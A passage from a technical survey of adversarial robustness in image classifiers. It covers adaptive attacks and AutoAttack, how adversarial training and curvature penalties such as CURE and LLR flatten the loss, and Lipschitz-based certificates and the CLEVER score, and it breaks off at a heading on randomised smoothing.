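*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network produce a particular output, and treats both as cases of "trigger overfitting". The comparison would fit the evidence that a linear classifier can often predict an image's class from its FGSM perturbation alone. A network that learned to predict the class from the perturbation would do very well on FGSM images but gain no protection against other attacks.

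Researchers haven't settled on one remedy. *SORA* (2026) proposes another fast training method and sorts the existing ones by strategy, including adding noise and adapting step sizes during training.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

Researchers who use attacks to measure robustness have responded to masking by improving the attacks. Athalye and colleagues argue that every defence proposal should include an adaptive attack, one designed after the defence is final and with full knowledge of how it works. They also ask for testable claims that state the norm, budget and level of access, preferably with published code and weights. They reject limits on the attacker's computing time, since a network that takes ten seconds to attack isn't more robust than one that takes one second.

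An evaluation that combines attacks should keep the best attack result for each image. Suppose one attack fools a network on half the images and a second fools it on the other half. Robust accuracy is 50% when measured with either attack alone, but 0% when the results are combined.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, turns this advice into a standard test. It combines four attacks that need no tuning for each network. Two are versions of APGD with different losses, one is FAB, and the last, Square Attack, searches at random using only the network's outputs. One of the APGD losses is the difference of logits ratio,

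$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, it equals $-2/4 = -0.5$. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 multiplies the top and bottom equally and leaves the value at $-0.5$, so this loss avoids the failure at the start of this section. Square Attack covers cases where gradients are useless for other reasons. According to Andriushchenko and Flammarion, Croce and Hein tested most of the recently published defences and found that those claiming to beat standard PGD training without extra data had overestimated their robustness.

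A fixed set of attacks makes results comparable, but it can't suit every defence. The ratio above needs a third logit, so Mahmood and colleagues had to drop the denominator to use it on their two-class ballot networks. A defence with a new kind of non-differentiable step may need a new approximation. Even attacks that suit the defence well give only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

Results since 2018 give reason for caution when an attack fails. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that Tramèr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break all thirteen defences they tested, which were published between 2018 and 2020. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes two later corrections. Kassis and colleagues found that software for diffusion-based purification, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a generative model, had computed gradients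 incorrectly. Li and colleagues found that some settings of TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, mask gradients and inflate the measured robustness.

Adaptive attacks don't always break a defence. *Keep It Real* (2025) studies defences that compress an image and reconstruct it before classification. One of them, Hyperprior, showed typical gradient masking and failed under adaptive attacks, but versions that reconstruct more realistic images lost only a little accuracy. Against one of these versions, attacks using the true gradients were the strongest or nearly the strongest, which suggests that masking wasn't its main protection. But at a budget of 16/255, approximate gradients sometimes produced a stronger attack than the true ones, so masking may have inflated its measured robustness at large budgets.

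## Does adversarial training move the boundary or only flatten it?

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) introduced multi-step adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues broke most of the 2018 conference defences but couldn't refute the claims for this method. Researchers later found by measurement that, in networks trained this way, the boundary is further from the images and the loss is closer to linear around them. The flatter loss may be why the boundary moved, or it may be a side effect.

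### One training step

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training instead minimises the loss on the worst allowed version of each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|r\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x+r, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is a fixed-budget attack, and the outer minimisation is training. For the attack, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point in the box of allowed images and repeats

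$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

where $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has left the box back to its edge. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255, they used a budget of 8 and seven steps of size 2. A pixel with the value 100 can therefore range from 92 to 108. Suppose it starts at 97 and its gradient entry stays positive. It moves to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107, and then stops at 108. If the gradient entry changes sign on the way, the pixel turns back, which is impossible in a single FGSM step.

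The training program then computes the gradient of the loss at the attacked image with respect to the weights and changes the weights slightly to reduce that loss. The next time the image comes up, PGD computes a new attack on it using the updated weights. Each update takes eight gradient computations instead of one.

By Danskin's theorem, this update reduces the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack has found a true maximum. Neither condition holds for a ReLU network attacked with PGD, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily. Their wide CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Network size also mattered, since some small networks trained against PGD gave every image the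 same label.

### What the inner search leaves open

PGD gives only a lower bound on the maximum loss within the budget, so a low loss under attack does not certify that an image is robust. If PGD found the true maximum, a value below $\log 2$, about 0.69, would be a certificate. The correct class would then keep more than half of the probability, so no change within the budget could alter the answer. Training reduces the loss at the points that PGD finds, but nothing in the procedure limits the loss at the points it misses.

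Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images to find out how much it misses. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the box, but with nearly the same loss and no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could exist. The restarts are weak evidence against such maxima because few runs would reach a narrow peak.

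The conjecture has held up fairly well. Croce and Hein tested published defences with AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Accuracy under attack fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04% for a released version of the CIFAR-10 network, and from 89.62% to 88.50% for the MNIST network at a budget of 0.3. On MNIST, the most effective component was the gradient-free Square Attack, which reduced accuracy to 88.56%, compared with 90.57% for the best gradient-based component. Stronger results from a gradient-free attack are a warning sign of gradient masking, but the two-point difference suggests that the gradient-based attacks missed few perturbations.

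### The loss becomes flatter

Adversarial training can move the boundary. Carlini and colleagues showed this for a small MNIST network by computing exact distances to the boundary. For larger networks, the evidence comes from attacks.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured how adversarial training changes the curvature of the loss. They took ResNet-18 networks with ordinary training and trained them further on DeepFool images, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Before and after this further training, they estimated the eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian with respect to the image. Each of the 3,072 eigenvalues gives the curvature of the loss along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The estimates came from comparing gradients at nearby points, which also works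 for ReLU networks.

Averaged over 100 test images, the original networks had a few large eigenvalues and many small ones. The further training greatly reduced the large ones. In cross-sections of the input space, the boundary was also flatter and farther from the image, which agrees with Paiton and colleagues' later measurements of the boundary itself.

Attack results changed as one would expect if the loss had become more linear. At a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the original network had 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under twenty-step PGD. After the further training, accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD, so FGSM's single step lowered accuracy nearly as much as PGD's twenty.

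A second measure of flatness is the worst error that the linear approximation makes anywhere in the box:

$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|r\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \big|\mathcal{L}(x+r) - \mathcal{L}(x) - r \cdot g\big|,$$

where $g$ is the input gradient at $x$. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured it on CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in the number of PGD steps used in training.

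| PGD steps in training | Typical size of $\gamma$ | Unaltered images | Under a strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

Flatness and robustness appear together between two and four steps, and further steps add almost nothing to the robustness.

The curvature of the loss can also fall without any change to the boundary. Suppose a two-class model has affine logits, and the correct class leads by 2 at the input. If that lead shrinks by 4 per unit of distance in the steepest direction, the boundary is flat and 0.5 away. The curvature of the loss in that direction is the squared slope times $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class, so here it is 1.68. Halving the logits reduces the curvature to 0.79 but leaves the boundary in place. Lower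 curvature may therefore partly reflect smaller logits.

Mądry and colleagues argued that a robust boundary has to be more complicated than an ordinary one, because it must separate boxes around the images instead of single points. This doesn't contradict the flattening, because the boundary may have to wind between distant images and still be nearly flat close to any one of them.

### Slope and curvature together

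Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a quadratic approximation of the loss to work out how curvature affects the distance to the boundary. With two classes, the label changes when the loss has risen by some amount $c$. If $\nu$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a perturbation of length $a$ raises the loss by at most $\|g\|_2\, a + \nu a^2/2$. Setting this equal to $c$ and solving for $a$ gives a lower bound on the length of the shortest perturbation $r^*$:

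$$\|r^*\|_2 \;\geq\; \frac{\|g\|_2}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|_2^2}} - 1\right).$$

As $\nu$ approaches zero, the right-hand side approaches $c/\|g\|_2$, the linear estimate of the distance. The bound is exact for the quadratic approximation if the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between these two directions rose from 0.43 before the training on DeepFool images to 0.90 after it. The cosine for random directions is about 0.02.

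The next table gives the distance when the two directions coincide and $c = 1$.

| | Curvature 24 | Curvature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Gradient length 0.1 | 0.28 | 10 |

Removing the curvature while keeping the gradient at 1 makes the distance to the boundary four times as large. Shrinking the gradient by a factor of ten while keeping the curvature barely changes the true distance, but the distance computed by a linear attack rises to 10. This is a simple case of gradient masking. Making both changes makes the true distance 40 times as large.

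A flat boundary can be arbitrarily close to the data, so flatness alone doesn't make a classifier robust. It only makes the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary accurate, whether that distance is large or small. With a gradient of length 100 and no curvature, the boundary is 0.01 away. The affine classifier with 10,000 pixels was fragile in this way.

### CURE: penalising a change in the gradient

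To find out whether flattening causes robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues flattened the loss without training on adversarial images. Their method, curvature regularisation (CURE), minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(x+hz) - \nabla\mathcal{L}(x)\big\|_2^2, \qquad z = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)}{\|\mathrm{sign}(g)\|_2}.$$

The difference between the two gradients is roughly $h$ times the Hessian applied to $z$, so the penalty is large when the loss curves sharply along $z$. CURE penalises curvature only in the direction of the gradient's signs, where it tends to be high, because penalising it in every direction would take far more computation. The method needs two gradients per image, and 20 epochs of training were enough when starting from an ordinary network.

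The length of the step is unclear. The paper sets $h$ to 1.5 and gives the pixel range as 0 to 255. With those values, the step would change each pixel by only 0.03 brightness levels, and CURE would penalise curvature at the image. If the range was 0 to 1, the step would change each pixel by about 7 levels, close to the budget of 8, and CURE would penalise bending across most of the box.

CURE raised accuracy under twenty-step PGD at 8/255 from zero to 36.3% on a ResNet-18 and 41.4% on a WideResNet. Adversarial training reached 43.7% and 45.8% on the same networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran two checks for gradient masking. Accuracy on the WideResNet was still 41.1% after a hundred PGD steps, and a gradient-free attack was less effective than PGD. The eigenvalue profile of the ResNet-18 also came to resemble that of an adversarially trained network. The researchers concluded that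 lower curvature causes the robustness of adversarial training and isn't a by-product. They suggested that the remaining gap with adversarial training came from poorly chosen settings or from effects that a quadratic approximation misses.

### LLR: penalising the error of the linear approximation

Local linearity regularisation (LLR), from Qin and colleagues, penalises the linearity error $\gamma$ directly. It is based on an inequality that holds for every perturbation in the box:

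$$|\mathcal{L}(x+r) - \mathcal{L}(x)| \;\leq\; |r \cdot g| + \gamma(\epsilon, x).$$

The loss can't rise much if the slope term and the linearity error are both small. LLR therefore minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\epsilon, x) + \mu\,|r_{\mathrm{LLR}} \cdot g|,$$

where $r_{\mathrm{LLR}}$ is the perturbation at which the linear approximation is worst. The inequality would give a certificate if one knew $\gamma$ and the largest slope term in the box. But LLR estimates $\gamma$ with a gradient search, which can miss the worst point, and it penalises the slope in only one direction. Like adversarial training, it comes without a guarantee.

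Qin and colleagues retrained the rival methods on the same architecture, a WideResNet with a smooth activation function, so their comparison is fairer than one between published networks. For their stronger attack, they targeted each wrong class separately, with 20 random starts and 200 steps.

| Training, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Unaltered images | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
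| TRADES | 87.40% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 52.99% | 51.13% |
| LLR without the slope term | 84.75% | 50.42% | 49.38% |

Adversarial training looks best under the weaker attack, but the stronger attack lowers its accuracy by five points and LLR's by only two. Some gradient masking may therefore remain after adversarial training.

AutoAttack later lowered the published CURE networks' accuracy under attack from 36.3% to 33.70% and from 41.4% to 38.50%. The best LLR network scored 52.84%, against a reported 52.81%, and was the only one of 49 tested networks whose accuracy did not fall. Thirteen of the others lost more than ten percentage points. Most of the robustness from both penalties was therefore real.

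LLR also needs a less thorough search than adversarial training. With only two search steps and no slope term, it kept 44.50% accuracy under the stronger attack, while two-step adversarial training kept none. A network can make a short attack fail by curving its loss surface, but LLR penalises that curvature directly. On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR with two steps had 47.0% robust accuracy, against 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps, and it trained in 7 hours instead of 36. The ImageNet result is less certain because it rests on 1,000 images and the weaker attack. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) uses a penalty on the same linearity error to prevent catastrophic overfitting.

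### Is flatness the cause?

CURE and LLR are interventions, so they are better evidence of cause than before-and-after measurements. Penalising curvature in the loss makes networks much more robust. But neither penalty changes curvature alone, because a steep slope also adds curvature to the usual loss.

The affine classifier with 10,000 pixels shows how. Its score is 1 and falls by 100 per unit of $\ell_\infty$ change, so a perturbation of 8/255 reduces it to $-2.14$. The logistic loss rises from 0.31 to 2.25, while the linear approximation predicts 1.16. The linearity error is therefore 1.09, even though the boundary is flat. The error comes from the loss function, which curves around the point where the predicted class changes. Dividing the weights by ten and adjusting the constant to keep the score at 1 reduces the error to 0.01. It also moves the boundary from a distance of 0.01 from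 the input to 0.1. A penalty on $\gamma$ can therefore move a boundary that is already flat.

Qin and colleagues prove a similar result for networks. Under a quadratic approximation, a small $\gamma$ forces the slope term to be small too, provided the correct class has a reasonably high probability. That explains why LLR works fairly well without its slope term, though adding the term raised robust accuracy by 1.75 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 on ImageNet. CURE has the same ambiguity, since shrinking all the gradients also shrinks the difference between them.

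The claim by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore needs a qualification. Flattening the loss across the box produces most of the robustness of adversarial training, but this flattening includes reducing the slope relative to the lead, and that reduction is what moves the boundary. The experiments don't show how much robustness would come from removing curvature while keeping the slope the same.

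### Robust accuracy since 2018

In 2026, Asante, Tetteh and colleagues, in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, still described adversarial training as one of the most effective defences. They report comparable or better robustness when PGD attacks only the 20% to 30% of images in each batch whose logits change most under harmless alterations such as flips and crops.

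*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 adversarially trained networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, none newer than 2024. The table combines its averages with the records from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024). The last column compares accuracy on unaltered images with that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture.

| Data and budget | Record robust accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
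|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 75.28% | 53.44% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 87.28% | 76.36% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 44.78% | 32.12% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 62.12% | 46.69% | 8.5 points |

The CIFAR-10 record was still the highest in Bunzel's survey, and it is 31 points above the AutoAttack result for the 2017 network. The last 1.6 points came from MeanSparse, which raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% by taking a network that had already finished adversarial training and replacing hidden values close to their average with the average itself. Amini and colleagues add this step only after training, partly because its derivative is zero. A zero derivative can also mask gradients, so the gain deserves some caution, and an attack adapted to this step would test it more strictly than AutoAttack's fixed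 set of attacks.

Adversarial training moves the boundary away from the training images, but new images may not benefit equally. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy keeps improving on the training images while it falls on test images. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes the problem as common and reports that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent it, although Rice and colleagues had found that classical regularisation didn't.

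More training data is another remedy. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images, with almost no image repeated. They fitted a formula for how the loss depends on network size and the amount and quality of the data. The formula helped them reach 74% robust accuracy, three points above the previous record, with 300 million generated images.

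The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors. The best network in the study used a little over $10^{21}$ operations, so the prediction extrapolates across nearly nine orders of magnitude and could be far off.

In a small study, people also scored only about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly one in ten no longer looked like its original class. For such an image, the correct boundary passes through the box. If the estimate is right, a network could reach 100% robust accuracy at 8/255 only by classifying some images differently from people.

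### Other budgets and other norms

A network trained at one budget may not be robust at a slightly larger one. Mądry and colleagues found that the accuracy of their MNIST network dropped sharply just past the training budget of 0.3. At 0.5 an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no network could do well. On CIFAR-10, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports that ten-step PGD training gave 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. Always giving the same answer would score 10%.

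Some of these budgets may be too large to be a sensible test. On ImageNet at 16/255, adversarial training and LLR both had less than 8% robust accuracy. Qin and colleagues found that the attacks had added faint parts of other objects to the images and, in one image of a bobsled, had erased the kerb beside it.

Robustness also transfers poorly between norms, partly because the sets of allowed perturbations have different shapes. Robustness within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 guarantees robustness only to $\ell_2$ perturbations of length up to 0.031, because a longer one could change a single value by more than 8/255. The usual $\ell_2$ budget is 0.5, about 16 times as large. The $\ell_\infty$ budget also allows all 3,072 values to change by 8/255, which gives an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74, more than three times the usual $\ell_2$ budget.

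Mądry and colleagues reported that their $\ell_\infty$-trained MNIST network kept good accuracy under PGD even at an $\ell_2$ budget of 4.5. This result may greatly overestimate the network's $\ell_2$ robustness, just as DeepFool greatly overestimated the $\ell_2$ distance to the decision boundary of a defended MNIST network. *Auto-ART* reports an average gap of 23.5 percentage points between robustness in one norm and robustness in the worst of several, across ten leaderboard networks trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness on CIFAR-10.

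## Which geometric quantities give guarantees?

The robust accuracies of adversarially trained networks are measured with attacks, so a better attack could lower any of them. A guarantee requires a lower bound on the distance from the input to the decision boundary. We can derive one from the margin, which is the gap between the predicted class's logit and the next highest, and the maximum rate at which that margin can shrink near the input. The margin is easy to compute from the logits, but the maximum rate is hard to find.

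### The margin and the Lipschitz constant

Let $M$ be the logit of the class that the network gives to the input $x$, minus the highest other logit. Its value at $x$ is the margin, $m$. Suppose that everywhere within distance $R$ of $x$, $M$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Then for any perturbation $r$ no longer than $R$,

$$M(x+r) \;\geq\; m - L\|r\| .$$

The right-hand side is positive when $\|r\| < m/L$, and the answer can't change while $M$ is positive. So no perturbation shorter than $m/L$ (or $R$, if $R$ is smaller) changes the answer. The smallest valid $L$ is the local Lipschitz constant of $M$.

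The slope at the image can't replace $L$. Suppose the margin is 1, and along one direction it shrinks at a rate of 1 for the first 0.1 and at a rate of 9 after that. Extrapolating from the gradient at the image puts the boundary at distance 1, but the margin reaches zero at 0.2. With $L = 9$ the certified radius is 0.11, which is valid but conservative, because it is calculated as if the margin shrank at a rate of 9 all the way.

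Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, derived a local version for networks with smooth activation functions. If the network gives $x$ the class $c$, its answer stays the same for every perturbation with

$$\|r\|_p \;\leq\; \max_{R>0}\, \min\left\{ \min_{k \neq c} \frac{z_c(x) - z_k(x)}{\max_{\|x'-x\|_p \leq R} \|\nabla z_c(x') - \nabla z_k(x')\|_q},\; R \right\},$$

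where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. To reach class $k$, a perturbation has to bring the lead over $k$ down to zero. The total fall is the sum of the slopes along the path, and it can't exceed the perturbation's length times the largest gradient norm on the way. The cap at $R$ is necessary because the gradient bound holds only inside the ball. In the example above, a ball of radius 0.1 contains no slope steeper than 1, which would give a radius of 1, but the cap reduces it to 0.1. A larger ball includes the slope of 9 and gives 0.11.

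Hein and Andriushchenko bound how fast the difference between two logits can change, instead of bounding each logit separately. If both logits rise by 100 per unit in the same direction, separate bounds would allow the lead to change by 200 per unit, although it doesn't change. They also argue for a local constant over a global one. The output of an ideal robust classifier barely changes within large regions but changes sharply between them, so a global constant reflects the sharp changes even for images far from them. In their experiments, the local constants were up to eight times smaller than global ones. For affine logits without pixel limits, their guaranteed radius is exactly the distance to the boundary. But they worked out the bound only for networks with one hidden layer and for kernel methods, an older type of classifier, because the computation grows rapidly with depth.

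### Multiplying the layers

For deeper networks, the simplest way to bound $L$ in the $\ell_2$ norm is to bound each layer. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so the product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on $L$.

If a two-class network has the margin as its single output and six layers of spectral norm 2, then $L$ is at most $2^6 = 64$, and a margin of 1 gives a certified radius of $1/64$, or about 0.016. If an attack changes the answer with a perturbation of length 0.5, the true distance to the decision boundary is between 0.016 and 0.5. In a network with a separate logit for each class, the gap between two logits can change $\sqrt{2}$ times as fast as the output vector, so the certified radius would be about 0.011.

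The product is usually far too high because it multiplies the layers' largest stretches, as if each layer's input always pointed in the direction that layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has spectral norm 2, but together they leave both numbers unchanged. Three such pairs have a product bound of 64 and a true Lipschitz constant of 1. The product also counts every ReLU unit as on, and it applies to the whole input space instead of the area around one image.

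*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) compares the product bound with two tighter certificates. Fast-Lip finds which units can switch within the ball and takes the worst case for each entry of the gradient, which gives an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant. Fast-Lin encloses each undecided ReLU unit between two parallel lines, derives an affine lower bound on the margin, and searches for the largest radius at which that bound stays positive. It doesn't use a Lipschitz constant. The table gives average $\ell_2$ distances to a randomly chosen wrong class for 100 images.

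| Network | Product bound | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 1.88 |
| MNIST, 3 layers | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 2.04 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 0.0033 | 0.014 | 0.077 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 0.0003 | 0.0041 | 0.059 | 0.97 |

On the seven-layer network, the attack's perturbations are over 3,000 times as long as the product bound and 16 times as long as Fast-Lin's radius. Results on tiny networks suggest that loose certificates cause most of this gap. For an MNIST network with two layers of 20 units, Fast-Lin certified an average $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.031, the exact distance was 0.078, and the attack found 0.081. With a third layer, the three figures were 0.023, 0.068 and 0.081.

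Even a loose certificate can prove that a defence moved the boundary. On an undefended MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 units, attacks reached a random wrong class with an average $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 0.148. For an adversarially trained network of the same size, Fast-Lin certified an average radius of 0.173. This is larger than 0.148, so adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images on average, provided the two samples of images are comparable. Defensive distillation raised the certified radius from 0.022 to 0.038, but both values are far below 0.148, so this increase doesn't show that the boundary moved.

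Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, measured the error in $L$ itself. Exact solvers for the distance to the boundary encode how a network computes its output. Jordan and Dimakis also encoded how it computes its gradient, then searched for the largest gradient in a region. On small networks that tell 1s from 7s, Fast-Lip's constant was 63% too high. The product bound, which needs an extra factor of $\sqrt{784} = 28$ to convert it from the $\ell_2$ norm, was 213% too high. The exact computation took 69 seconds on average for 60 hidden units, versus 0.002 seconds for Fast-Lip. They also proved, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, that any error factor an efficient algorithm can guarantee must grow almost in proportion to the size of the network.

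### Networks built to have a small constant

Because $L$ is hard to bound after training, one can instead design the network so that $L$ is small from the start. Shrinking the weights of a trained network is not enough. In the six-layer example, halving every layer's weights reduces the bound on $L$ from 64 to 1, but it also reduces the margin from 1 to $1/64$, so the radius stays the same. The limit on $L$ has to apply during training, when the network can still learn a large margin under it.

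One method, power iteration, repeatedly multiplies a vector by a layer's matrix and its transpose until the vector points in the direction the layer stretches most. The stretch in that direction is the spectral norm, which the training program can use to scale the layer down. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that this takes little computation but that the product of the spectral norms over all layers may still be a loose bound.

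The bound is less loose if every layer preserves lengths, as a rotation does. Such a layer stretches no direction more than any other, so multiplying the layers' largest stretches no longer gives a total that the network can't reach. Sorting the numbers in a layer, instead of setting the negative ones to zero, also preserves length. If the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the certified $\ell_2$ radius is the margin divided by $\sqrt{2}$, so a margin of 0.71 certifies a radius of 0.5. Finding this radius takes no more computation than classifying the image.

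These networks give up some accuracy on unaltered images, and the method can't certify a standard network that is already trained. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, call the numerical bounds for standard networks "vacuous". An ordinary penalty on large weights is not a substitute, since Jordan and Dimakis found that on a synthetic dataset it produced a higher exact Lipschitz constant than no penalty. Training on FGSM images lowered the constant more than any other method they tried.

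### CLEVER: estimating the constant from samples

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried to extend the certificate to large networks by estimating $L$ instead of bounding it. Their score, CLEVER, uses the gradient of the margin at random points in a ball around the image. In their experiments, they drew 500 batches of 1,024 points and kept the largest gradient norm from each batch.

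They then applied extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. If the distribution of the maxima settles into a stable form as the batches grow, that form must belong to one of three families. One of these, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper limit. Weng and colleagues fitted it to the 500 maxima and used its upper limit as their estimate of $L$. The CLEVER score is the margin divided by this estimate, capped at the radius of the ball.

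The score is not a lower bound, even when nobody tries to manipulate it. On ImageNet, the average $\ell_2$ score for ResNet-50 with random target classes was 0.30, below the 0.65 distance of Carlini and Wagner's attack, as a lower bound should be. But for Inception-v3, another ImageNet network, the score exceeded the length of a successful perturbation on 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. Weng and colleagues point out that the excess was fairly small. On a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, however, the average score for the runner-up class was 0.60, more than twice the attack's average distance of 0.26.

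Weng and colleagues checked that the reverse Weibull distribution fitted their samples, and the fit passed statistical tests for nearly all images. A good fit doesn't rule out a steep area that no sample reached. In 3,072 dimensions, half of a ball's volume lies in the outermost 0.02% of its radius. The experiments used balls of radius 5, so uniform sampling in the $\ell_2$ norm puts nearly every point almost exactly 5 away from the image. The attack's perturbations averaged only 0.2 on their CIFAR-10 convolutional network, so the samples provide little information about the slopes close to the image, which matter most.

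*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a counterexample. Suppose every pixel is rounded to one of 255 levels before the image enters a fragile network. Rounding hardly alters the image, so the network is about as fragile as before. But its output is now constant between jumps, so the gradient is zero at practically every point one could sample. CLEVER therefore gives the network the highest possible score, as if its output were constant everywhere.

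The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions that jump, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a short, steep ramp. The ramps barely move the boundary, but they make the network's true Lipschitz constant enormous, so the valid radius $m/L$ is close to zero and useless as a certificate. Samples are less likely to land on narrower ramps, so the sampled score is far too high.

Goodfellow added that rounding on a computer turns every non-constant function into a step function. Units inside the network can also saturate so much that the computer stores their gradients as zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a good score could come from either a robust network or a failed estimate. He noted that CLEVER only estimates a bound and so does not guarantee one.

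*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replies that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids saturation in the softmax, and that its random samples are likely to include points outside a small area of masked gradients. For non-differentiable steps such as rounding, the researchers apply BPDA, the substitute derivative that Athalye and colleagues used against thermometer encoding. They also say that CLEVER is for designers who know what their network contains.

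They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network. With random target classes, the average score was 0.36 for the plain network, 0.26 when they reduced the images to three bits per colour, and 0.28 when they compressed them. Neither step raised the score, so these two forms of masking didn't make the network appear more robust when measured by CLEVER with BPDA.

The reply covers only masking that the user knows about. Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates if the user finds and removes the cause, but he was concerned about causes that nobody notices. Using logits also doesn't help if units deeper in the network saturate. With BPDA, the sampled gradients come from a substitute for the defended network, so the theorem no longer applies to the network in use. CLEVER can show that a defence adds little, but a high score warrants as much suspicion as a failed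 attack.

The estimate can also be too high, which is the safe direction. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compares CLEVER with a method that computes guaranteed bounds on $L$. CLEVER's estimates were on average about 1% lower than those bounds. At one point during the training of a ReLU network, however, CLEVER put the constant at about 127, although it was below 4 at every other point. The guaranteed method showed that the 127 was an error.

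*On Extensions of CLEVER* also describes a certificate based on curvature. It applies to the margin a formula that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derived from a quadratic approximation of the loss. The result is a guarantee if $\nu$ bounds the curvature throughout the ball, not only at the image. In the earlier example with a gradient of length 1 and curvature of 24, a margin of 1 gives a certified radius of 0.25. The Lipschitz certificate gives 0.18 because it uses the steepest slope in the ball for the whole distance. Weng and colleagues also estimated the curvature bound by sampling, so their second-order score has the same weakness as the first-order one. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the second-order score averaged 0.026 for the runner-up class, compared with 0.024 for the first-order score. For random classes, it averaged 0.036, compared with 0.049.

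### Randomised smoothing

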